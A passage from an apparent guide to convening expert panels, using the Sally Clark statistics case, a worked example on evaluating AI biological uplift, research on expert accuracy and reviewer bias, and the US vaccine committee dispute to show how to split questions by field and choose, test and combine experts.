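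Even a correct figure for two cot deaths would not have shown that Clark was probably guilty, because it is also very rare for a parent to murder two babies, and the jury had to decide between these rare explanations. Among a billion families like the Clarks, each with two babies, about 14 would lose both to cot death at Meadow's rate. At an invented murder rate of one family in 500 million, a parent would have murdered both babies in 2 families, so about seven in eight of the bereaved families would be innocent. If the rate were 1 in 10 million, there would be 100 guilty families, and most of the bereaved families would be guilty. Without an estimate of the actual murder rate, a jury can't tell from the 1 in 73 million figure which explanation is more likely.

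Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It means treating the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

The deaths could also have had causes other than cot death or murder. Most of the doctors agreed that Harry's death wasn't a true cot death, and several would have recorded the cause as unascertained. The court noted that the 1 in 73 million figure was irrelevant once the jury decided that one of the deaths was not a cot death.

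### Why nobody stopped the error

The table splits the question in the Clark trial as a convener might have, and shows who dealt with each part in front of the jury.

| Part of the question | Field | Who addressed it at trial |
|---|---|---|
| What do the injuries and tissue samples show? | Paediatric pathology | Several experts on each side |
| Did an infection kill Harry? | Microbiology | Nobody, because the laboratory results hadn't been disclosed |
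| How common is cot death in families like this one? | Epidemiology of infant death | Meadow, from the study, and one of its editors |
| Does one cot death make another more likely? | Epidemiology, genetics and statistics | The same editor, briefly |
| How do the rival explanations compare once two babies have died? | Statistics | Nobody |

The editor, Professor Berry, was a medical expert for the defence, and he told the jury that simply squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. The jury therefore had to choose between two eminent doctors on a question of statistics. Statisticians such as Dawid, a former vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, examined the argument only after the trial.

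The jurors also saw the study's table without the text around it. That text explained that the figures were meant to help health services find families who needed support, and that they left out other factors that might run in families. The researchers could be experts on which families need a health visitor, but that would not make their table useful for deciding whether a particular death was natural. A convener who splits a question should therefore check what question each borrowed number was meant to answer.

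Clark's barrister challenged the figures in cross-examination but didn't ask the judge to exclude them. The judge warned the jury that courts don't convict people on statistics and that one cot death doesn't rule out another, but didn't explain what was wrong with the number.

Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The appeal judges thought the exact figure unimportant, because the prosecution's broad point was that repeated cot deaths are very unusual. They also rejected the complaint that Meadow had gone beyond his expertise, since his own conclusions rested on medical evidence. This reply seems to overlook the danger that the jury would rely on the number even if Meadow did not. The judges accepted the criticism about the prosecutor's fallacy but considered the rest of the case overwhelming.

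The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because of the undisclosed laboratory results. The judges added that the statistical point would probably have been enough on its own to allow the appeal if the lawyers had fully argued it. They suspected that the racing comparison had strongly influenced the jury.

### How the regulator treated Meadow

MOJO's *On This Day, 2003* (2020) recounts that the Royal Statistical Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor objecting to the calculation, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck Meadow off in July 2005. In February 2006 a High Court judge overturned the decision, partly on the ground that a regulator couldn't discipline an expert witness over evidence given in court. The Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006) describes the final ruling that October, in which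 the Court of Appeal held that expert witnesses have no such immunity but decided by two judges to one that Meadow wasn't guilty of serious professional misconduct.

One issue in *General Medical Council v Meadow with HM Attorney General* (Medical Law Reports, 2007) was whether Meadow's failure to point out his lack of expertise amounted to misconduct. CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian* takes its title from his defence and finds some truth in it, because the figure was in the study. Satta's account of trespassing would also partly support him, since it allows experts to repeat what a specialist says. But the defence covers only the figure, not the racing comparison Meadow supplied himself or his omission of the study's qualifications.

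### The duty to declare limits

English procedure now requires expert witnesses to say where their expertise ends. Rule 19.2 of the Criminal Procedure Rules 2020, *Expert’s duty to the court*, required experts to define their areas of expertise in their reports and in the witness box. When testifying, they also had to alert the court to any question whose answer would fall outside those areas. This duty overrode any obligation to whoever was paying them. According to the Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* (2025), new rules took over in October 2025. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) still include a rule 19.2 with the same title. In civil cases, under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, experts should likewise make clear when a question falls outside their expertise.

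A convener can easily borrow this rule, and members can also declare their limits with each judgement. But declaring limits works only if experts notice when they reach one, and they may often fail to. An expert who thinks they are only quoting a figure sees nothing to declare. With a grid, the chair knows before the meeting that a question about combining probabilities should go to the statistician, or that the panel doesn't have one.

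The English rules require experts to define their expertise in writing before anyone questions them. Panels tend to lack this requirement, which would let the chair compare each answer with the expert's definition.

### A worked example from AI evaluation

Suppose a government asks a panel whether an AI model materially raises a novice's ability to do dangerous biological work. Answering takes more than biology, although biologists would be the natural choice for the panel. The table splits the question into four parts and shows who covers each one on an imaginary panel of a virologist, a machine-learning engineer and a clinical trialist.

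| Part of the question | Field | Evidence that would help | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which difficulties usually stop a novice, and is the model's advice on them sound? | Laboratory biology | Specialists' assessment of answers, tests of practical knowledge | Virologist |
| What can the model do when a skilled user draws out its full ability? | Evaluation of AI models | Repeated tests with good instructions, tools and plenty of computing time | Machine-learning engineer |
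| Do novices with the model achieve more than novices without it? | Trial design and statistics | Randomised trials on safe tasks | Clinical trialist |
| Who might attempt such work, and with what skills and resources? | Study of likely actors | Past cases, research on terrorism and crime | Nobody |

The convener should find someone who studies likely actors, or have the panel state its assumptions about them. The virologist could probably also question the trialist about whether the safe tasks resemble the dangerous ones, so that cell of the grid would show a member who can question an expert.

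The word "raises" in the government's question calls for a comparison. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this comparison "harmful capability uplift" and define it as people's performance with the AI model divided by their performance without it. People working without the model should still have ordinary resources such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Google once asked experts whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such a test can show whether a model's answers are right, but not whether they add anything to what people could find elsewhere.

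*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial of the kind the third row needs. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the other group (about five) completed the core tasks, which wasn't a significant difference. With counts that small, the true ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the completion rates alone can't rule out that AI help doubled people's chances.

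The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning a trial around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard the pooled result is fairly reassuring, but it is less so for a panel worried about a doubling, which falls within the range.

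The trial provides much less evidence on the other rows. The novices used the models in their own way, so a user with better training or tools might have got more out of them. Today's models are also considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory may not resemble the people a government worries about. Somebody who knows the laboratory work has to judge whether success on the safe tasks predicts success on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem and check how well performance on one task predicts performance on similar tasks.

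Expert forecasts can cover all four parts at once, which makes them useful but hard to interpret. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the team until after 2030, but the Institute and its partners found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already had.

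The experts were wrong by at least five years about the speed of AI progress, which is in the second row of the table and which biologists don't study. This mistake didn't invalidate the 1.5% estimate, because the Institute asked about the risk *if* models reached that level. Any panel can protect its estimates in the same way by using the conditional claims that Ballantyne allows experts to make.

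The 1.5% still combines a judgement about laboratory work with one about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and a virologist may know little about the second. The estimate is also hard to check, because a risk of 1.5% a year means about one event in 67 years. A panel could use the forecasts to see how worried specialists are, and Hong's trial to see what novices achieved. If the two seem to disagree, that may be because they cover different parts of the question.

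### Whether covering more fields improves accuracy

*The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* (Calabrese, Pezzuto and colleagues, 2021) measured how diagnostic accuracy changed as more specialties took part. The study covered 27 people who died in a hospital in Padua, Italy, in spring 2020. Doctors who weren't lung specialists had given all of them a main diagnosis of severe COVID-19 pneumonia. Lung specialists and radiologists reviewed each case separately and then together, and pathologists then joined them with a single sample of lung tissue. The researchers compared every diagnosis with the full autopsy result.

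| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Lung specialists | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Radiologists | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Lung specialists and radiologists | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Pathologists | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| All three specialties | 25 of 26 (96%) |

Most of the rise from 41% to 96% has causes other than combining fields. The non-specialists' score of 41% results from how the researchers chose the patients. All 27 had the same original diagnosis, which counted as fully correct only for the 11 who had COVID-19 pneumonia and nothing else of note. Most of the others had COVID-19 pneumonia alongside another condition, such as bacterial pneumonia or cancer. The researchers counted the original diagnosis as mainly wrong in 5 cases, or 19%.

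Adding other specialties to the best-placed one also helped little. The pathologists alone were right in 25 cases. The full team was also right in 25, though it judged one fewer case because one patient had no usable scans. The pathologists had an advantage beyond their training, because they saw tissue from the same lungs that were examined at autopsy.

The study covered 27 patients at one hospital, so it can't show exactly how much discussion helps. But its results fit the case for splitting a question by field, because adding the specialty with the most decisive evidence helped far more than having two other specialties talk to each other. A convener should therefore fill the most important gap in the grid before adding members for breadth.

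### When splitting fails

A split can mislead a panel when the answer to one part depends on the answer to another. Suppose that 90% of the people who might attempt some dangerous task are complete novices, who succeed 1% of the time with or without an AI model. The other 10% have some training, and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 30%. A trial of novices would correctly find no effect, but the model would roughly double the overall success rate, from 1.9% to 3.9%.

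In this invented example, the trialist and the specialist in likely actors could each answer their own part correctly and the panel could still get the wrong answer. To avoid this, the actor specialist should first describe the types of people who might try, and the trialist should then estimate the effect for each type. The convener can look for such links between parts by asking each expert which of the other answers would change their own. If there are several links, the experts involved should probably work on those parts together.

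The Clark case also had parts that interacted. The Court of Appeal criticised the 1 in 73 million figure because it encouraged jurors to treat the two babies' deaths as a package, when they had to return a separate verdict on each. But the medical evidence on the two deaths had to be considered together. The judges held that if Harry might have died naturally, no one could safely conclude that Christopher had been murdered, because the evidence about Christopher was too weak on its own.

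A split can also leave out something important. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined Harry, sent samples to a laboratory, which found a potentially lethal bacterium in several places, including the normally sterile fluid around the brain and spine. Williams considered the results, discounted them and didn't mention them in his evidence. The judges described his approach as tantamount to saying "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". At the second appeal, one specialist thought infection was the most likely cause of death, while another thought the findings didn't fit that explanation. The judges found the two specialists equally impressive.

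A grid with a column for evidence would have shown this gap as an empty cell beside Harry's name. A list of fields alone might not have exposed it, since both sides knew that microbiology mattered and had seen Christopher's test results. One prosecution expert had assumed that Harry's tests showed nothing significant. The jurors came close to finding the gap when they asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, but the answers didn't mention the abnormal results. A convener can ask every member what they looked at and what they set aside, and can treat a layperson's puzzled question as a possible sign that the grid is missing a row.

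Even a careful convener can leave out a field. The four-part table for the AI question, for example, has no row for controls on the supply of materials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts thought that mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would lower the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. The danger a model adds therefore depends partly on supply checks, but a panel of biologists, engineers and trialists might not think to invite someone who runs them. Before settling the membership, the convener could show the draft table to a few people from outside the listed fields and ask what else could change the answer.

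## Choosing and testing panel members

Once the convener knows which fields a question needs, they have to find experts in those fields. Credentials can rule out candidates who have never worked in a field, but they are a poor guide to which of the rest will be most accurate. Self-ratings and colleagues' opinions add less than one might expect, because both seem to rest largely on the same credentials. Test questions measure accuracy directly, but the convener needs many of them to rank candidates reliably.

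### Credentials and reputation

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the most highly regarded experts give the best answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in fields such as epidemiology, animal health and ecology. Participants ranged from near-novices to people with more than 40 years of experience. They described their backgrounds, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would do on a test. They then answered five to ten factual questions on the workshop's topic.

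Participants largely agreed about who the best experts were, and in every workshop they expected more of people with longer experience. They formed these views quickly, and in two of the workshops each introduction took only about a minute.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The six correlations between people's status among their peers and the accuracy of their first answers ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, with positive figures meaning that better-regarded people were more accurate. None was statistically significant, but four were positive, and in a workshop of 21 people a correlation must be about 0.43 to reach significance. Their average, weighted toward the larger workshops, is about 0.19, which narrowly misses significance and would explain less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since scores on five or ten questions depend a lot on luck,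 which weakens correlations. Reputation probably has some value, but a convener who insists on the most eminent candidate is likely to gain little accuracy.

This finding applies to choosing among people who already work on the subject. The workshop organisers invited everyone for their relevant training or experience, so the study can't show how the participants would have compared with experts from another field. A credential in the specific subject can matter a great deal in that comparison. On the GPQA science questions, specialists scored nearly twice as high as scientists from other subjects.

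A small example from medicine suggests that a narrow but relevant credential can be a better sign of competence than a more prestigious one. In *The Power of Multimodality in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a few clinicians took a 25-question examination in wound care. A surgeon with ten years of wound work got 24 right and a certified wound care nurse got 23, while internal medicine physicians with a general background in palliative care did substantially worse. A convener who ranked these candidates by length of medical training would have put the nurse last. The example is little more than an illustration, because so few people took part, and the nurse had presumably studied similar material for the certificate.

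Credentials are therefore most useful as a threshold. If a row of the grid calls for someone who "has measured lead in household water", the convener should check that the candidate has done so. Beyond that, counting publications or years of service probably won't help much.

### Self-rated expertise

In Burgman's workshops, participants' ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, and neither was much use for predicting accuracy. A colleague's recommendation is therefore weak confirmation of a candidate's self-rating, because both people may be relying on the same CV. Most participants rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did, so boasting doesn't explain why self-ratings predicted accuracy poorly.

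Self-ratings work better for the rougher question of whether someone is in the field at all. The PhD holders in Hansson's survey claimed about three times as much knowledge of their own discipline as of others. Conveners can get more out of self-ratings by asking what people have done instead of how expert they feel. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes a scale of this kind that the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for research funders, uses.

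| Rating | What the reviewer is confirming |
|---|---|
| 1 | This is my specific area of active research, and I know the current publications thoroughly |
| 2 | This is my general area, I could apply the techniques with little difficulty, and I have some contact with people who work on it |
| 3 | This is related to my area but outside it, and I have little or no contact with people doing similar research |
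| 4 | This is at most peripheral to my discipline |
| 5 | I know about this only from extra reading and a general interest in science |

People can easily be wrong about whether they are experts, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether they could run a particular assay or when they last spoke to someone who runs it. The scale also has separate questions about knowledge of the literature and contact with the field, both of which outsiders tend to lack. Levy and Varley would expect contact to matter for knowing which published results researchers in the field still believe.

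The scale is less useful once people have agreed to serve. Around 90% of the reviewers in Gallo's data rated themselves 2 or better, apparently because people accept invitations that match their work. A convener should ask members to rate themselves on each row of the grid, not on the panel's topic as a whole, since a virologist who chooses 1 for laboratory work may choose 4 for trial design. The convener can then use the ratings to decide who reads which papers first, but shouldn't use them to decide whose answer to believe when two members who both chose 2 disagree.

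### Writing test questions

A test question is one whose answer the convener knows and the member doesn't. Burgman and colleagues recommend that test questions cover the kinds of question the panel will have to answer. For a panel with mixed membership, the convener would write some for each row of the grid and give them to everyone who will vote on that row. The convener probably already knows that the panel's virologist is good at virology, but would need test questions about costs to find out how well the virologist estimates them.

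The main difficulty in testing members is finding questions whose answers they can't already know or look up. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished results, data from earlier case studies, and data from other places. For the panel on lead pipes, the convener could use a survey from a similar city and ask how many of the 200 homes tested had lead above the legal limit. For the panel on AI and biological risk, someone with early access to Hong's trial could have asked members to predict what share of novices would complete the core tasks with AI help and without it. A member who predicted 40% with help and 10% without would have overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much the AI models would help them, since few novices in either group succeeded.

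In the workshops, participants answered each question in four steps:

1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the truth?

The best guesses measure accuracy, and the ranges measure calibration. Someone might guess that 30 of the 200 homes exceeded the limit and be 80% confident that the true figure is between 20 and 50. If it is 62, the guess was far off and the range missed too. Over a set of questions answered with 80% confidence, about one range in five should miss, so a single miss is no cause for concern.

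Someone who knows the field has to check that the test questions are clear and fair, because a convener from outside it may write questions that specialists would find ambiguous. In Burgman's workshops a participant did this, usually the person who had arranged the meeting. A specialist who won't serve on the panel is a better choice, because the checker sees the questions in advance.

Conveners may worry that senior people will refuse to sit a test. Only one of the 124 workshop attendees refused to share their estimates, but a professor whom a minister has personally invited may be less willing than someone who came to a workshop. It would probably help to include the chair and to present the test as practice in giving numerical judgements, which it also is.

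### How many questions a test needs

Burgman and colleagues leave this open, and the answer depends on what the convener wants to learn. Suppose one candidate would get 80% of such questions right in the long run and another would get 60%. A short test will often miss this large difference in ability. The table shows how often the weaker candidate would match or beat the stronger one, assuming each answer is independent of the others.

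| Number of questions | Chance that the weaker candidate ties or wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 8% |
| 50 | 2% |

The workshops used five to ten questions, so they would often have ranked two such people wrongly. This also weakens Burgman's claim that each group contained at least one consistently accurate person, whom only a test could identify. With so few questions, luck alone would put somebody near the top of each group, and someone else might do best on a second test.

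A convener needs fewer questions to detect serious overconfidence. If members give ten ranges with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated member will very rarely have six or fewer that contain the true answer. Someone whose ranges contain it half the time, which is slightly better than the IT professionals and students managed, will score six or fewer about 83% of the time. Ten questions per field are therefore enough to identify most badly overconfident members, but not to choose between two reasonably calibrated ones. With four fields and two minutes per question, the test would take 80 minutes.

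The questions also need to come from different sources. If all ten concern the same trial, a member who has misunderstood it may get them all wrong, and the convener will have learned about only one mistake.

### Using invented terms

A convener can also check members for overclaiming with a list of real and invented terms from a field they will judge. For biologists joining a panel on AI models, the list might include the real terms "data contamination" and "refusal rate", along with "residual elicitation index", which is made up for this example.

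The number of real terms a panel member claims to know is of little use unless the convener compares it with the number of invented terms they claim to know. Suppose member A claims to know 11 of 12 real terms and two of three invented ones, while member B claims to know seven of the real terms and none of the invented ones. The gap between the rates for real and invented terms is 25 percentage points for A and 58 for B. B may know less of the vocabulary than A, but the convener can put more trust in B's claims of knowledge.

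If the test includes only three invented terms, a member's claim to know one of them is weak evidence. The claim may even be true, because researchers often coin phrases and a plausible invention may already exist in a neighbouring subfield. Before the test, the convener should search for each term and ask a specialist whether it resembles anything real. Overclaiming is only moderately related to overconfidence, so it is better to discuss a poor result with the member than to exclude them because of it.

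### Close and distant reviewers

The people who know most about a piece of research often have a stake in it. They may work on the same problem, cite the applicant's papers or compete for the same money. Many funders and journals have to decide how close a reviewer can be to the work, and their records are the best evidence of how that closeness affects judgement.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose members knew who had submitted each application. She measured closeness by whether members had cited the applicant's work. Applicants with closer ties to the committee were more likely to get funding, partly because of favouritism, but members were also better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so a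 funder that insists on impartial reviewers may fund worse research. Gallo and colleagues summarise her results as showing that the use of these ties raised the correlation between funding decisions and application quality by 30%, which would take a correlation of 0.20 to 0.26.

That is an average over all applicants, and the harm falls mainly on people without connections. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby." A measure of the quality of submitted applications leaves out the research such people never propose.

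In an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), reviewers gave worse scores to biomedical applications that were closer to their own work, even when the applications were highly innovative. The researchers assigned reviewers at random, withheld the applicants' names, and measured closeness by comparing subject keywords. They attributed the harsher scores to specialists noticing more of an application's weaknesses. They doubted that reviewers were sabotaging rivals, because scores worsened steadily with closeness, whereas sabotage would more likely cause a sudden drop among direct competitors.

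Gallo and colleagues then checked whether this held in ordinary reviewing, where reviewers know the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 applications from 2009 to 2012, scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Reviewers with more self-rated expertise were again harsher. On average, scores improved by about 0.28 for each point that expertise fell on the five-point scale above. Two specialists who rated their expertise at 1 might therefore give an application 2.3, while two reviewers who rated theirs at 3 would give it about 1.7. With a funding cut-off of 2.0, which Gallo and colleagues used in part of their analysis, the application would be funded only if the less expert pair reviewed it.

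These results conflict less than they seem to. A reviewer who cites an applicant's papers has a social as well as an intellectual tie to the applicant, and knows more about the applicant's record than a keyword match would provide. Li also studied committees' decisions after discussion, while the other two studies used individual scores. Knowing the topic could make reviewers stricter about methods, while knowing the applicant could make them more trusting. Gallo and colleagues found some support for this, since expertise affected senior reviewers' scores less, and senior reviewers are more likely to know the applicants.

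Only Li had a measure of how good the applications were, so the other two studies show that specialists are harsher but not whether they are right. Greater expertise also did not make reviewers agree more. In Gallo's data, pairs of reviewers with higher expertise agreed on whether to fund a top-scoring application 33% of the time, compared with 35% for pairs with lower expertise.

Differences between applications accounted for 23% of the variation in the scores in Gallo's study. The other 77% came from differences between reviewers and from chance, and expertise explained very little of it. The average of two reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.37, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency. With five reviewers, the calculated reliability would rise to about 0.60. A convener who can add reviewers may gain more by doing so than by searching for reviewers whose expertise matches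 perfectly, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

Conveners should at least avoid comparing specialists' scores on one proposal with outsiders' scores on another. Giving every proposal the same mix of specialists and outsiders is fairer. This matters most for interdisciplinary work, because few reviewers know all of it well. Gallo and colleagues point out that their results imply such proposals would get more favorable scores, yet other research had found the opposite. Perhaps reviewers judge the part they know harshly and are unimpressed by the rest.

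Large conferences use software to match reviewers with papers, usually by comparing a submission's text with each reviewer's publications. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested several such programs in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*. They collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who judged their own expertise on papers they had read. The programs then predicted which of two papers a researcher knew more about. They were wrong on 12% to 30% of the easy pairs and 36% to 43% of the hard ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Such software can probably produce a useful long list from thousands of names, but it is much weaker at distinguishing someone in the field from someone in an adjacent field, which is the distinction a convener most needs.

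### What AI oversight bodies require of members

The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts to advise on general-purpose AI models and to warn the regulator about large-scale risks from them. Article 68 requires each member to have expertise in AI, to be independent of any company that provides AI systems, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission picks the members and must ensure fair representation by gender and geography.

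The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets broader criteria. It calls for 40 members with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields and an interdisciplinary perspective, balanced by region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and members must disclose their interests.

The EU text defines expertise much more narrowly than the UN text. Large-scale risks from AI include help with biological weapons, and a virologist who has never worked on AI would struggle to meet the EU's first condition. The EU panel may therefore have to consult outside virologists, or its AI specialists will end up judging the virology themselves. The UN's wording allows a virologist on the panel but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for one. Regional balance is a reasonable aim for a world body, but it doesn't give the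 panel an expert on each part of a question.

The EU's independence rule has the same drawback that Li found at the NIH, because many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them. A panel could hear from these people as witnesses without giving them a vote, which would bring in their knowledge and limit their influence.

Neither text requires a test of accuracy, though judging "accurately" is one of the EU's conditions. A short set of test questions would be a natural way to check it. A government or company hiring outside auditors for an AI developer could also ask each firm to name the person who will cover each row of the grid. A firm's reputation is an even weaker guide than an individual's, because the well-known partner may not do the work.

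### The dispute over the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, accusing the committee of conflicts of interest and saying a new one would restore public trust. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the replacements in court.

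The case depended on which expertise counts. US law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints for the work they do. This committee's charter also calls for members who know immunization practice and public health, or who have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. In March 2026, the district judge reviewed the members one by one in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). He accepted that many had extensive expertise in their own fields, but found that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines.

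Six others appeared to have no relevant experience: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. Three more had arguably relevant experience, but not enough. One was a professor of operations management with two papers on vaccines, both released within months of his appointment. Another had worked on early mRNA technology more than thirty years earlier. The third was an epidemiologist with 115 publications, but the court had no evidence that any of them related to vaccines. Murphy called the new members "distinctly unqualified" for the committee's specific function.

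Murphy also criticised how Kennedy had chosen the members. Selection had usually taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and an in-depth review. The new process took less than four months, even by the most generous estimate. Murphy thought it had tainted the whole committee, so he blocked 13 of the 15 appointments, including those of some members he hadn't found unqualified.

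The government replied that the members all had advanced degrees and varied clinical and research backgrounds. On appeal, its lawyers object to what they call "judicial credentialing" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). They argue that the judge identified no standard for deciding who was qualified, and that appointments harm nobody because the committee's advice has no effect until an official adopts it. They also argue that any order should have covered only enough appointments to correct an imbalance. The law professor Jonathan Turley makes a similar criticism in *Murphy's Law* (2026), saying that the law leaves "fairly balanced" largely undefined, which allows a court to micromanage a committee's membership.

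Each side is partly right when the committee's question is split by field. According to its charter, the committee considers how diseases spread, whether vaccines are safe and effective, how good the evidence is, what vaccination costs and how to carry it out. A member can be an expert on one of these without being a vaccine specialist. The epidemiologist could plausibly assess evidence on infectious disease, and the heart specialist had a doctorate on inflammation of the heart muscle, a rare side effect of mRNA vaccines. Treating "vaccines" as a single field may undervalue these two members.

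But every member votes on every recommendation. In December 2025 the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns, leaving the choice to parents when the mother tests negative. Knowing about inflamed heart muscle is little help with that decision. The committee could have consulted the heart specialist on heart risks as a nonvoting adviser and kept the voting seats for people who could judge most of the questions. A panel on which most members lack experience of its central subject also differs from one that has added a few outsiders.

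Nobody in the case measured how accurate any member was. Murphy relied on job descriptions and publications, and he noted that the members might have relevant experience the government hadn't shown him. Burgman's results suggest that counting papers is a poor way to rank people within a field, but the GPQA results suggest that someone with plenty of experience in a field will do better than someone with none. So Murphy's argument against the first six members is stronger than his argument against the epidemiologist.

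The legality of blocking the appointments was still unsettled when the appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the chief judge, David Barron, said the order lacked an explanation of why blocking the appointees was legally justified. A lawyer for the medical groups defended the order as important protection for public health. The government had appealed only the block on the appointments, not the suspension of the new committee's votes and of a cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. The committee hadn't met since March, so the country had no working panel to recommend new vaccines.

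### Politics and the choice of experts

Whom people consider an expert in such disputes may depend heavily on whom they agree with. UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose* describes three studies by Mertcan Güngör, Nathan Ballantyne and Jared Celniker (2026). In the first two, members of the public said they valued relevant degrees and research experience, and they trusted fictional experts with these qualifications more. In the third, 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher was either an experienced physician or a mechanical engineer with little relevant background, and supported abortion rights, opposed them or stated no position.

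Agreement with the researcher's politics affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. People trusted an engineer who shared their view as much as a physician whose view they didn't know. A physician who disagreed with them got no more trust than an engineer. The bias was equally strong on both political sides. People who trusted a researcher for political reasons also rated that researcher's degree as more relevant and experience as more extensive than the biography justified.

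Abortion is an unusually divisive subject, and the participants were laypeople reading short biographies, so the effect may be smaller for a civil servant filling a panel on water pipes. But the inflated ratings suggest that any convener who favours a candidate for political reasons may sincerely believe they chose on merit. The convener can reduce this risk by writing down what each row of the grid requires before seeing any names. An assistant can then remove the candidates' public positions on the issue from their CVs, so that whoever compares the CVs with the requirements doesn't know which side each candidate is on.

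## Collecting and combining the panel's judgements

A panel should usually collect private estimates before its members talk, let them discuss their reasons, and then collect private estimates again. It should combine the answers with a formula, so that the most senior or persistent member doesn't decide the result. It is less clear which formula to use. In past studies, weighting members by their scores on test questions usually beat giving everyone equal weight. But those scores depend heavily on luck when there are only ten questions, and researchers don't yet know how well a good score in one field predicts good judgement in another.

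### One session, step by step

Suppose the panel on lead pipes has to estimate how many homes would exceed the legal limit for lead if inspectors tested 200 of them. The session could run as follows:

1. Before any discussion, each member privately gives a range, a best guess and a confidence level, as on the test questions.
2. For each sub-question, the member declares whether it is inside, near or outside their field.
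3. A member who has no sound basis for an answer may abstain and give a short reason.
4. An analyst puts the ranges on a common scale and shows them to everyone under code names.
5. The members discuss why their answers differ.
6. Each member privately gives a second estimate, and may also change their declaration or abstain.
7. The analyst combines the second estimates by a rule that the convener chose before seeing any answers.

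The best-known procedures don't include the declaration or the right to abstain as standard steps. The case for them rests on how experts judge outside their field, not on trials of the steps themselves. Members will probably declare more accurately if the three labels refer to what they have done. On the American Institute of Biological Sciences' scale, for example, ratings of 1 and 2 could count as "inside", 3 as "near", and 4 and 5 as "outside". The chair should question the "near" answers most closely, because experts most easily mistake a new problem for a familiar one in neighbouring fields.

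Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise against weighting people by anything except their past performance on similar tasks, and call self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts bad substitutes. This argues against giving answers declared "outside" half the weight of "inside" ones. A safer use of the declarations is to calculate the combined answer twice, with and without the outsiders. If the engineer who measures lead says 60 homes and two outsiders say 20 and 25, the average is 35 with the outsiders and 60 without them. The chair then knows that the answer depends on who counts as an expert. If the two averages are close, the panel can move on.

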